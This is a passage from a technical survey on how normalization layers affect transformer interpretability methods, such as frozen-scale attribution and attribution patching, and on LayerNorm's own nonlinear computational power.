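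Golden's matrices are more informative than the trivial matrix because they come from the model's own weights, but they depend on what the analyst freezes. The MLPs in Llama models multiply two factors, Swish(Wx) and Zx, where Swish(a) = a · sigmoid(a). Golden freezes the first factor and keeps the second linear. Freezing Zx and the sigmoid instead, and keeping Wx linear, would give the same output from different matrices, which could assign different importance to each token.

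Even with a sensible choice of what to freeze, the linearized model measures contribution rather than cause. Chen and colleagues studied prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Alice", along with control prompts in which no name repeats. In the controls, known circuit components in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often among the main contributors to the connections under study. Components in the first layer contributed about equally often with both kinds of prompt, much as a bias would. A single prompt can't separate contributions that depend on the repeated name from those that appear either way.

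### Testing the graphs by perturbation

Freezing the scale guarantees the correct result on the original run, so Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the underlying model. They typically set a group of features to the negative of its usual value, run the model from there, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For example, when Haiku computes 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changes the answer from 95 to 98, while the features for the rough size of the sum change little.

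These runs keep the attention patterns fixed but almost certainly recompute the normalization scales, since Ameisen and colleagues don't mention fixing the scales there and contrast the underlying model with the replacement model on this point. The checks therefore include normalization effects that the graphs leave out.

Intervention experiments don't test every part of a graph equally well. Because the intervention fixes MLP outputs over a range of layers as well as attention patterns, a direct effect of one feature on another is nearly certain to appear. It is more informative to check whether a change continues along a chain of several features. When Ameisen and colleagues removed individual features on 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the influence predicted by the graph and the actual effect on later features was 0.72.

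The predicted sizes are much less reliable. In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, these changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Over more layers, the error in size became "catastrophically" large, while the directions got worse only gradually. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing denominators cause this. This is plausible because a working normalization stops an overly long vector from making every later input too large, as it does in GPT-2 Small. Recomputing the scales in the replacement model would test the explanation directly.

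Frozen scales work better when the aim is only to rank components. Chen and colleagues used them to score how strongly each component influences later attention layers or MLPs. They then tested the scores by subtracting each component's output from the residual stream just before those layers' normalizations, so the model recomputed the scale. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the scores and the resulting rise in perplexity was between 0.72 and 0.96 among components in the same layer.

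Freezing the scale is also safer when the change to the residual stream is small. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) remove only the part of a component's output that lies along one direction a later head uses to choose where to attend. This often changed the model's behaviour measurably, yet the stream kept almost the same length and its cosine similarity to the original was about 0.99. For a change this small, the recomputed scale is nearly the same as the frozen one.

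## When the frozen scale gives wrong attributions

Freezing the scale can give a wrong prediction of what the output would be without a component, as it did for the MLP in the earlier four-coordinate example. For the final normalization, a short formula gives the error.

### The error formula

Let r be the final residual stream at one token, with the gain, bias and centring already folded away, and let c be one component's write. Call the normalization scale of the stream s(r). The analyst reads the stream along a direction u, which may be one token's row of the unembedding or the difference between two tokens' rows. Direct logit attribution uses the frozen scale to estimate the component's contribution:

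u · c / s(r)

For the recomputed-scale effect, the analyst subtracts c from the final stream, computes the scale afresh, and takes the drop in the output:

u · r / s(r) − u · (r − c) / s(r − c)

Since u · r is the sum of u · c and u · (r − c), subtracting the frozen estimate from this effect leaves

u · (r − c) × (1/s(r) − 1/s(r − c))

The first factor is the contribution of the rest of the stream along u, and the second is the change in 1/s when c is removed. The frozen estimate is wrong because removing c rescales the rest of the stream.

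Let r = (6, 8, 0, 0), c = (0, 8, 0, 0) and u = (1, 0, 0, 0). The root mean square of r is 5. The first coordinate of c is zero, so the frozen estimate is 0. Without c, the stream is (6, 0, 0, 0) and its root mean square is 3, so the output rises from 6/5 = 1.2 to 6/3 = 2. The recomputed-scale effect is therefore 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, which matches the formula's result, 6 × (1/5 − 1/3).

The model with one head and one neuron from the previous section shows how uneven the errors can be. Its final stream was (5, −3, −1, −1), and the logit was 3.

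| Component | Frozen-scale estimate | Recomputed-scale effect |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −1 | −1.24 |
| Head | 3 | 3 |
| MLP | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 1.76 |

The frozen-scale estimate for the head is exact because the embedding and the MLP cancel along u, leaving nothing to rescale. The estimate for the MLP is entirely wrong. The effects computed with a recomputed scale also don't add up to the logit, so they can't be treated as shares of it.

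Suppose a component supplies a fraction p of a positive logit, and removing it shortens the stream by a fraction q. The remaining logit is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times the original, so removing the component lowers the logit only if p is larger than q. For the MLP in the table, both are one third, so removing it leaves the logit unchanged. For a head with p = 3% and q = 1%, the recomputed effect is about 2% of the logit, and the frozen estimate of 3% is about 1.5 times that. Small changes in scale can cause large relative errors because they act on the whole remaining logit, while a single head supplies only a small part of it.

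The error is small in absolute terms when the write is small, because removing it barely changes the scale. It is also small when the rest of the stream contributes little along u. If u is the difference between two candidate answers, this means the other components together favour neither answer much. The error is large when a long write points the same way as the rest of the stream and the other components contribute a lot along u. Removing a write one tenth as long as the final stream shortens the stream by 10% if the two point the same way, but by only 0.5% if the write is perpendicular to everything else.

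A small write can still have a large relative error. Halving a very short write roughly halves both its effect and the error, so their ratio stays about the same. In the extreme case, when a short write is exactly parallel to the residual stream, removing it and recomputing the scale leaves the logit unchanged, but the frozen estimate of its effect is a nonzero fraction of the logit.

The error also depends on where the logits' zero point lies, because a 1% rescaling changes a logit of 100 by 1 but a logit of 10 by only 0.1. Centring the unembedding keeps a shift common to all logits from being counted in the error.

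### The size of the error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues computed the effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small on the logit of the correct next token, once with the layer normalization scale frozen and once with it recomputed. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from The Pile, a large text collection. The mean absolute difference between the two effects was 49% of the mean absolute recomputed-scale effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

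In a copy of the model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, the error was 58% (interval 39% to 75%). The two intervals overlap so much that the increase may be due to chance. In a copy without normalization, the error was exactly zero. It had to be, because a constant scale makes 1/s(r) and 1/s(r − c) equal, so this result confirms that the calculation was correct but adds no further evidence.

The 49% is a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't mean that each attribution is wrong by about half. Baroni and colleagues averaged this way because they found that the ratio of error to effect wasn't consistent across samples, so an analyst can't correct the frozen estimates by multiplying them all by the same factor.

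The measurement covers only the attention heads of one small model and the logits of single tokens. The error could be larger for an MLP that writes a longer vector than any head. Many circuit studies use the difference between two logits, and the error might be larger or smaller there, depending on how much the other components raise one logit above the other.

Errors of this size can change how components rank. Suppose head A supplies 5% of a logit and head B supplies 3%. Removing A shortens the residual stream vector by 4%, while removing B leaves its length unchanged. The frozen scale ranks A above B. Recomputing the scale after each removal reverses the order, because removing A then lowers the logit by only about 1%, while removing B still lowers it by 3%.

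### Which quantity a researcher should want

Papers use the term "direct effect" for different quantities. Baroni and colleagues use it for the recomputed-scale effect and treat direct logit attribution as an approximation to it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses it for the frozen-scale estimate. Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, because the first counts the rescaling as part of the effect and the second counts it as a reaction to the effect.

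The frozen scale suits questions about how a particular output was produced, because its contributions add up to the actual logit. It also handles redundancy better than recomputing the scale does. Suppose ten heads write the same vector and the stream contains nothing else. Removing one head shortens the stream vector without changing its direction, so each head's effect is zero when the scale is recomputed, even though the ten heads together produce the entire logit. With the scale frozen, each head gets a tenth of the logit.

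*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a similar problem in attention with Judea Pearl's firing squad example. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot is fatal, stopping one soldier does not save him. Testing the soldiers one at a time would suggest that neither contributed to the death.

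The recomputed scale suits questions about interventions, such as how deleting a head's direct contribution would change the prediction. It also captures the effect of components that work mainly by changing the norm of the residual stream, such as the entropy neurons described later. The frozen scale attributes almost no effect to these components.

However, both quantities hold the outputs of all later components fixed, so neither gives the full effect of removing a component from the model. In a real ablation, later heads and MLPs receive a different input and may produce different outputs.

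Computing both the frozen-scale and recomputed-scale attributions takes little compute. Removing a component's write c from the residual vector r leaves a vector with squared length |r|² − 2 r · c + |c|², so an analyst who has recorded the writes can find every recomputed scale without running the model again. A large gap between the two attributions shows that the component's importance depends on which question the analyst is asking.

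### Self-repair through the final normalization

When researchers ablate a component that contributes a lot to an output, the output often changes less than they expected. They call this self-repair because other components seem to compensate for the loss. Self-repair complicates circuit analysis, where ablation is a standard test of whether a component matters.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual attention heads in several families of language model. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, ran the rest of the model, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's frozen-scale contribution. If the contribution fell by 0.5 and the logit fell by only 0.2, self-repair was 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token.

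They had expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the compensating, but part of it came from the final normalization. The clearest evidence comes from the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. This model's attention and MLP layers work in parallel, so nothing lies between that layer and the output except the final normalization and the unembedding. If k is the old scale divided by the new one, the change in the logit is

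(k − 1) × original logit + k × change in the head's contribution

When the stream gets shorter, k is above 1, and the first term amplifies the logit that the other components have already built up. Rushing and Nanda measured k for one head in that layer, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer:

| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which k was above 1 |
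|---|---|
| Its output on unrelated text | 90.66% |
| Its average output | 98.75% |
| Zeros | 100% |

They suggest that the residual stream gets shorter because a head that strongly supports the right token probably writes in the same direction as other components that support it. Removing the head's write therefore reduces the stream's length, and a replacement write from unrelated text is unlikely to restore it.

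Rescaling the logits by a factor k of only 1.02 is enough to matter. If one token's logit is 10 above another's, the rescaling widens the gap by 0.2. For comparison, a head's own contribution already counts as significant at about 1. Zeroing the output of another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct logit, even though that head had been contributing to it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models, the final normalization compensates for around 30% of a head's frozen-scale contribution on average. They advise readers to treat this rough figure as a sign that the effect exists. They computed the percentage separately for each of the top 2% of tokens and, because dividing by very small contributions gives extreme values, set anything below 0% to 0% and anything above 100% to 100%. This clipping can produce a positive average from noise. For example, if half the tokens had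 −100% and half had +100%, the true average would be 0% and the clipped average 50%. In places, the paper also describes the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Normalization doesn't explain all self-repair. In one well-studied task, GPT-2 Small has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have identified three heads that mainly copy the right name, and eight backup heads that take over if those three are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the three copying heads lowered the logit difference between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68.

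Gong and colleagues searched for backup heads by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads present and once without them. Ablating a backup head should have a larger effect when the main heads are absent. To check whether rescaling caused this increase, they repeated the test with every normalization scale fixed at its value from the original run. About 80% of the increase remained for the known backups, so these heads do respond to the loss of the main heads.

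Freezing the scales also made backups easier to tell from other heads, raising the score from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With working normalization, the effects of non-backup heads also grew when the main heads were removed, but with frozen scales they shrank on average. Freezing was the better choice here because the question was which heads change their behaviour, and rescaling can make a head's effect grow even when its output is unchanged.

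Rushing and Nanda see self-repair through normalization as a side effect of the mathematics, not something the model learned to compensate for damage. They suggest that researchers either avoid replacing outputs with zeros, which changes the stream's length most, or freeze the normalization scales during ablation. Using a replacement from a similar prompt can also make the frozen-scale estimate exact at the final normalization. This happens when the new stream is as long as the old one, so that k is 1, even if the replacement changes the stream's direction a lot.

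### Why gradients fail on whole residual vectors

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from a similar prompt and measures the change in the output, so it needs a separate run of the model for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all these changes at once by multiplying the difference between each activation's two values by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Nanda calculates in *Attribution Patching* that this is about 30,000 times as fast as activation patching for testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

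In Nanda's experiments on the task with two names, attribution patching gave good estimates for head outputs and most layers' outputs, but poor ones for the first MLP and the whole residual stream. Nanda had expected it to work almost perfectly on the residual stream near the last layer, where little computation remains, and blamed normalization for the failure.

Layer normalization has zero derivative along the radial direction, so a gradient estimate can miss a change that a frozen-scale estimate captures. Suppose the final stream is (10, 0, 0, 0) on one prompt and (0, 10, 0, 0) on the other. Both have a scale of 5, and with u = (1, 0, 0, 0) the output falls from 2 to 0. The gradient at the first stream predicts no change, because one part of the difference between the streams is radial and the other is orthogonal to u. The frozen-scale estimate is −10/5 = −2, which is exactly right because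 the two streams have the same length.

More generally, if patching turns the final stream by an angle θ and keeps its length, the gradient's estimate is off by (1 − cos θ) times the original logit. That is about 1.5% of the logit for a turn of 10 degrees and 50% for 60 degrees. Patching a single head usually turns the stream only slightly, but patching the whole stream replaces it with a different vector.

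Nanda proposes holding the denominators constant, as in relevance propagation, and considers this principled if the model doesn't use normalization for meaningful computation, and "pretty broken if it does". The same article lists other steps where gradients can give inaccurate estimates, including the softmax in attention and the activation functions in MLPs. For example, a neuron that is firmly off has a gradient near zero even if the patch would switch it on.

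### Removing normalization brought no gain

Baroni and colleagues tested whether normalization was the main problem. They applied both kinds of patching to three versions of GPT-2 Small: the original, one with ordinary fine-tuning, and one without normalization. They used 480 prompts for the task with two names and patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching was known to work badly.

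For each layer, they added up the absolute errors over all token positions in the ordinarily fine-tuned model and subtracted the same total for the model without normalization. A positive difference would mean that removing normalization helped. The mean difference across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, which showed no sign of improvement. They concluded that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinearities.

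The result is consistent with the calculation for the final normalization. Baroni and colleagues patched the stream before a block, so at least one attention layer and one MLP always came after the patch. Without normalization, a longer stream vector gives these layers a proportionally larger input, which could push neurons or attention weights into regions where gradients are less reliable. The resulting errors might cancel any improvement from simpler normalization, though Baroni and colleagues didn't test this.

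### Relevance patching holds the denominator constant

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) kept the original models and changed how the software computes gradients. Relevance patching, or RelP, multiplies the difference between two activations by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, described in the previous section. The backward pass treats normalization denominators as constants, as Nanda had proposed. RelP requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

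They compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the task with two names. The table gives a selection of the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship:

| Model and activation | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
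| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP was better for the residual stream and MLP outputs in all eight models tested. For attention outputs, it was better in seven models and slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. Qwen2-7B, the largest model, was difficult for both methods.

The improvement doesn't come from normalization alone, because RelP also changes the gradients of activation functions. GPT-2's activation function multiplies each input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, and RelP treats that factor as a constant. A neuron's coefficient then depends on the fraction of its input that it passes on, rather than on the function's slope at that input. In models whose MLPs multiply two signals, RelP also halves the gradient of the product.

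### Do the results conflict?

RelP gave better estimates by treating normalization as linear, whereas Baroni and colleagues found no gain from making normalization linear in the model itself. RelP also replaced the ordinary gradients for the activation functions, which Baroni and colleagues kept. The results are compatible if activation functions cause most of the error, or if fixing normalization helps only once the other gradients are fixed as well.

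The experiments also measured success differently. A correlation ignores errors that scale all estimates by the same factor, while a sum of absolute errors includes them. Researchers could isolate the effect of normalization by running RelP on the original GPT-2 Small, first with only the normalization rule and then with only the rule for activation functions.

The closest existing test comes from Edin and colleagues. Their method, GIM, combines frozen normalization scales with changes to the gradients of the attention softmax and of products. They used it to rank input words by importance, then turned off one part of the method at a time. One of their scores measured how far the model's prediction fell when they removed the highest-ranked words, so higher is better. Unfreezing the scales lowered this score from 0.69 to 0.36 for Llama 3.2 1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, but raised it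 from 0.63 to 0.81 for Qwen2.5 3B on hate-speech detection. Freezing helped in most of the models, but not reliably in all of them.

Whether freezing helps also depends on what the estimate is for. On a benchmark that tests how well a circuit preserves a model's performance, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching applied to the connections between components. But *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) checked estimates for individual heads against activation patching results and found GIM less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. For GPT-2 on the task with two names, GIM's error for the five most important components was 55%, compared with 18% for ordinary attribution patching.

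GIM's errors on single heads make sense because the model recomputes its normalization scales when one head is patched, so the measured effect includes compensation that GIM leaves out by design. When a researcher removes many components together, the remaining ones are less able to compensate, so an estimate that ignores compensation can be more useful. GIM's other two changes may also contribute to the errors.

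The accuracy of a frozen scale also depends on the size of the patch. For a very small change, freezing the scale omits the first-order change in scale, which the ordinary gradient correctly includes. For a large change that preserves the stream's length, the frozen scale is exact at the final normalization, unlike the gradient. This fits RelP's results in GPT-2 Small, where RelP was much better for the residual stream and slightly worse for attention outputs. Patch size can't be the whole explanation, because RelP improved the estimates for attention outputs in the other seven models.

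### Correcting the gradient instead of freezing the scale

Zhang and Wang's own method keeps the ordinary gradient and adds a second-order term, which describes how the gradient changes along the patch. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the correction is ½ δᵀHδ. H covers the entire network after the patch, so the correction includes the curvature of normalization, attention and MLPs. The software can compute the correction without building all of H, using about three times as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

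For GPT-2 on the task with two names, correcting the patch in one step reduced the error from 18% to 12%. Dividing the patch into five steps and correcting each one reduced it to 3%. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same task, the error fell from 20% to 8% with one step and to 3.5% with five. A single step can overshoot when the patch is large, and in Pythia-410M it raised the error from 22% to 47%, although five steps reduced it to 18%.

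Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. They treat normalization as nearly linear under normal conditions, which agrees with Baroni and colleagues' result. However, they didn't measure how much of the curvature comes from normalization, so their paper isn't independent evidence that its share is small.

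Another way to correct the estimates is to measure some effects exactly. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error in a test on GPT-2. Many components' errors on the same prompt also had the same sign. Their method measures a small sample of components by activation patching and shifts the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. With the same amount of compute, this reduced the average error by up to 26% compared with measuring only the components that seemed most important.

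Normalization could produce such shared errors. A small patch perpendicular to the final stream always lengthens it slightly, so normalization shrinks the existing logit whichever component the analyst patches. The gradient misses this second-order effect, so the errors all have the same sign. Other nonlinearities could produce the same pattern, and the study didn't separate their contributions. The correction doesn't depend on knowing the cause, because the exact measurements include every nonlinearity after the patch.

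## What normalization can compute on its own

The division in layer normalization is a nonlinear function that a network can use, although freezing the scale treats it as a nuisance. With linear layers around it, the division can serve the same purpose as an activation function such as ReLU. Some proofs about what transformers can compute depend on it.

### Two small cases

With only two coordinates, LayerNorm computes the sign of their difference, which a linear function cannot do. Centring the input (a, b) gives ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2), and the standard deviation is |a − b|/2. Dividing by it gives (1, −1) if a is larger and (−1, 1) if b is larger. The inputs (3, 2.9) and (300, 2) therefore give the same output.

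RMSNorm produces a smoother curve when one coordinate is constant. For the input (x, 1), the outputs are √2 x/√(x² + 1) and √2/√(x² + 1):

| x | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1.41 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

The first output is nearly proportional to x when x is small and levels off at ±1.41, like the S-shaped activation functions of older neural networks. The second output depends on the size of x but not on its sign. A linear layer before the normalization can move the curve or make it steeper. For example, the input (5x − 10, 1) puts the steep part at x = 2.

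A frozen scale hides this computation, because it attributes the second output entirely to the constant 1 and not at all to x.

### Networks with no other nonlinearity

Winsor (2022), in Conjecture's *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, trained small networks that consisted only of linear layers and normalization. These are the toy networks that Heimersheim cited as a reason to take normalization seriously. Winsor explains them through two operations on points that lie on a circle of radius 1:

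- **Stretching** one axis before normalizing pushes points towards the two ends of that axis. If a point's horizontal coordinate is 0.5 and a linear layer multiplies it by 5, normalization brings the point back to the circle at 0.94. This approximates a sign function, which could turn a temperature into "hot" or "cold".
- **Shifting** the circle before normalizing folds it. If a linear layer adds 2 to every horizontal coordinate, the leftmost and rightmost points both end up at 1, while the top and bottom points end up at 0.89. This approximates an absolute value, which could separate extreme temperatures from ordinary ones.

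One of the networks, with three neurons per layer and two normalizations, had to separate two classes of points arranged in interlocking spirals. After training, one class formed a cap on a sphere and the other a ring around it, so a plane could separate most of the points. A deeper network learned to fold up a sphere divided into eight parts, with neighbouring parts in opposite classes. Winsor also mentions that a network of this kind can solve MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. That is weaker evidence of nonlinearity, because a linear classifier can recognize about nine in ten of those digits.

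Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, proved how far this can go. Their first example is "exclusive or", where (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class and (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the other. No straight line separates the classes. Their solution takes three steps:

1. A linear layer maps each point (x, y) to ((x − y)/√2, 0.5). The first class lands on (0, 0.5), and the second on (−0.71, 0.5) and (0.71, 0.5).
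2. Dividing each vector by its length gives (0, 1) for the first class, and (−0.82, 0.58) and (0.82, 0.58) for the second.
3. The second coordinate is now 1 for the first class and 0.58 for the second, so a threshold between them separates the classes.

The general theorem is that a network with three neurons per layer can correctly classify any m distinct points, however they are labelled, using at most m − 2 LayerNorms for two classes and at most 2m for more than two. Three neurons are enough because centring removes one dimension, so the normalized points lie on a circle.

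In the proof, Ni and colleagues build the network by repeating the step above. They first place all the points on a line, then pick the leftmost point and the nearest other point with the same label. A linear layer shifts the line so that these two are equally far from zero on opposite sides, and lifts the line off the axis. Normalization then puts both at the same height on the circle, and keeping only the height merges them. With two classes, every point between the chosen pair has the other label, so any other points that merge also share a label. With more classes this can fail, so they add steps that break the symmetry before merging.

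The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, and its proof gives a way to compute them from the labelled points. Neither shows that training would find these weights or that the network would classify new points well. The network's depth grows with the number of points, so this is an inefficient way to compute. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and LayerNorm without the small constant ε.

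Ni and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after giving the images random labels so that a network could only succeed by memorizing. A linear classifier got 18.51% of the training images right. A network of linear layers and LayerNorm, with 256 neurons per layer, reached 55.85%. Replacing LayerNorm with batch normalization brought no improvement over the linear classifier, as expected of an operation that is linear once its statistics are fixed. On randomly labelled MNIST digits, LayerNorm raised accuracy much less, from 15.38% to 19.44%.

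The division is a weak nonlinearity in a wide layer because all the coordinates share one divisor. When Ni and colleagues split the 256 neurons into 32 groups and normalized each group separately, an eight-layer network memorized every label in both datasets. With 128 groups of two neurons each, performance collapsed. LayerNorm on two coordinates keeps only the sign of their difference, which also leaves training with no useful gradient. Standard transformers normalize the whole residual stream as one group, so their division is only weakly nonlinear.

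### What attention gains from centring and scaling

LayerNorm can also change which attention patterns are easy to produce. In *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, Brody, Alon and Yahav argue that centring helps a head attend to all tokens equally, and that scaling lets it attend most to any token.

A head's score for a token is the dot product of the token's normalized vector k with a vector v, which combines the query with the head's query and key matrices. Centring makes the coordinates of every k add up to zero. So if v is a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1), every score is zero and the head attends equally to every token.

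Equal attention is useful for finding the most common token in a sequence. Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with eight coordinates on this task, with sequences of 50 tokens drawn from 20 types. Over ten runs with LayerNorm, the model learned to point v along (1, 1, …, 1). When they removed centring, making the operation similar to RMSNorm, the model still learned the task but needed three times as many steps.

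An RMSNorm model lacks the shortcut that centring provides, but its heads can still attend equally to all keys. A head can do this by setting its query or key matrix to zero, which makes every score zero. A linear layer before the normalization can also do the centring. Brody and colleagues found the effect mainly in small models and suggest that larger ones learn other solutions.

Scaling can let a query select a key that no query could select otherwise. Suppose a head attends over four tokens with the vectors (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, −3) and (0.5, 0.5). The last vector lies inside the triangle formed by the others, so it is a weighted average of them. Its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can never be the highest. Even for the query v = (1, 1), which points in the same direction as the last vector, the scores are 3, 3, −6 and 1. RMSNorm gives all four vectors the same length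 and changes the scores to 1.41, 1.41, −2 and 2, so the last token now gets the most attention.

A linear threshold can separate each vector from the others in any set of vectors on a sphere that point in different directions, because a vector's dot product with itself is larger than its dot product with any of the others. The same holds for RMSNorm, which also puts vectors on a sphere. The gain and bias don't change this, because neither puts one vector inside the convex hull of the others.

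Brody and colleagues measured how often keys are unselectable by training four-layer language models with eight coordinates on Wikipedia. Without scaling, 51.0%, 32.2%, 34.7% and 36.8% of the keys in the four layers were unselectable. With scaling, every key was selectable, as the geometry guarantees, and the model reached a lower loss on both training and test text. The model without scaling could not give its highest attention to some words important to the meaning, such as "offensive" in a film review.

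The theorem's guarantee is weaker in a real attention head. A head usually projects the stream to far fewer dimensions, often 64 or 128, which limits the directions that v can take. Vectors on the surface of a sphere can land inside it when projected to fewer dimensions, so normalizing the stream doesn't make every token selectable by every head.

However, the problem may hardly exist at that size. A random vector very rarely lies inside the convex hull of a few thousand others in 64 dimensions, but often does in eight. Brody and colleagues likewise expect layer normalization's scaling to matter less in large models. Their results therefore show an advantage for tiny transformers but provide little evidence about current language models.

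### Amplifying small differences

Theorists use normalization to get around a limit on attention. When a head averages over n tokens, changing one of them changes the average by only about 1/n. Hahn proved in 2020 that a similar limit applies to a whole transformer if its position embeddings are bounded and its other operations are Lipschitz-continuous. A function is Lipschitz-continuous if the distance between any two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their inputs, as is true of matrix multiplication and ReLU. Such a transformer can still give the right answer on long inputs, but the probability it assigns to that answer approaches one half as the input grows.

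Without ε, LayerNorm violates the Lipschitz condition. With two coordinates, the inputs (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are almost the same, yet the outputs are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No Lipschitz constant K is large enough for every such pair, because the inputs can be arbitrarily close while the outputs stay the same distance apart.

Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of techniques for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, give a recipe for using this. Suppose one coordinate holds a difference that may be as small as δ, and a later step needs to know its sign:

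1. Store every value x together with −x, so that the mean is always zero and centring changes nothing.
2. Use an MLP to clip every coordinate to δ or −δ.
3. Apply LayerNorm, which divides by δ and turns every coordinate into 1 or −1.

The clipping is necessary because normalization divides every coordinate by the same number. Normalizing (0.001, −0.001, 1, −1) directly gives 0.0014 for the first coordinate, barely larger than before. If the MLP first clips the vector to (0.001, −0.001, 0.001, −0.001), normalization gives (1, −1, 1, −1). The method therefore erases the size of everything else in the vector, and it works only if every coordinate is at least δ in absolute value before clipping.

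Layer normalization helps transformers compare counts that are nearly equal. The proof in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) stores counts as averages over the tokens so far and compares them by subtraction. If one symbol occurs 501 times in about a thousand tokens and another 500 times, the averages differ by only about 0.001. Yang and colleagues describe how the proof then uses LayerNorm to amplify this difference to ±1.

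Normalization is also useful because it removes a vector's length. Suppose a head stores the count 3 at position 10 as (0.3, 0.1), which is the count and 1, each divided by the position. At position 20, the same count becomes (0.15, 0.05). Normalization maps both to (1.34, 0.45), so a later head can recognize that the counts are equal. Theorists call this a layer-norm hash. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) uses it for some constructions but ignores normalization in the rest, as many expressivity proofs do.

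### A transformer that recognizes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that decides whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. This task, called parity, is difficult for attention because changing any single symbol changes the answer. Let k be the number of ones, and n the length of the string plus a special start token at position 0. Leaving normalization aside at first, the model works as follows:

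1. The embedding at position i records the symbol, the fraction i/n, and +1 for even positions or −1 for odd ones.
2. A head attends equally to all tokens and writes two averages: k/n, the fraction of ones, and 1/n, which comes from the single start token.
3. An MLP marks position k. It adds max(0, k − i − 1) and max(0, k − i + 1), subtracts twice max(0, k − i), and divides by n. The result is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else.
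4. Two heads at the start token average the marks over all positions. One favours odd positions. The other favours even positions and reverses the sign of its output.
5. The sum of the two outputs, s, is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

For the string 10110, k is 3, so the mark is at position 3. The head that favours odd positions gives it more weight, so s is positive. For even n, s is ±2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the heads favour odd or even positions. One factor of 1/n comes from the size of the mark and the other from the attention it receives.

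Chiang and Cholak ran the model on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it classified all of them correctly. But with c = 1 and n = 1,000, |s| is only 0.0000015, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 50.00004%.

Normalization can make the model's confidence independent of string length. Chiang and Cholak first store every value with its negative, as in the recipe above. The MLPs have no biases, so rescaling their input only rescales their output, and the sign of s stays correct. They then add a layer that sets every coordinate to zero except two, which hold s and −s. If the vector has d coordinates, its standard deviation is |s|√(2/d), and LayerNorm without ε turns s into ±√(d/2). With 18 coordinates, the result is 3 or −3 for a string of any length. The output layer can multiply it by a large number to bring the model's confidence as close to 100% as desired.

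### Why ε limits the amplification

*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that LayerNorm with a positive ε can enlarge a small change in its input by a factor of at most 1/√(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the input. All standard implementations use a positive ε, and with the usual value of 0.00001 the factor is at most about 316. This bound makes LayerNorm Lipschitz-continuous, so Hahn's limit applies again.

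The last step of the parity model shows the effect. The table takes c = 1 and applies only the final normalization:

| Length n | s | Normalized, ε = 0 | Normalized, ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.042 | 3 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 3 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 3 | 0.0005 |

At length 6, ε makes almost no difference. At length 1,000, the division makes s about 316 times as large, but s is still close to zero. Chiang and Cholak saw the same pattern in their full model. With a positive ε, confidence was better than without normalization but still fell as strings got longer, and with ε set to zero, confidence did not depend on length.

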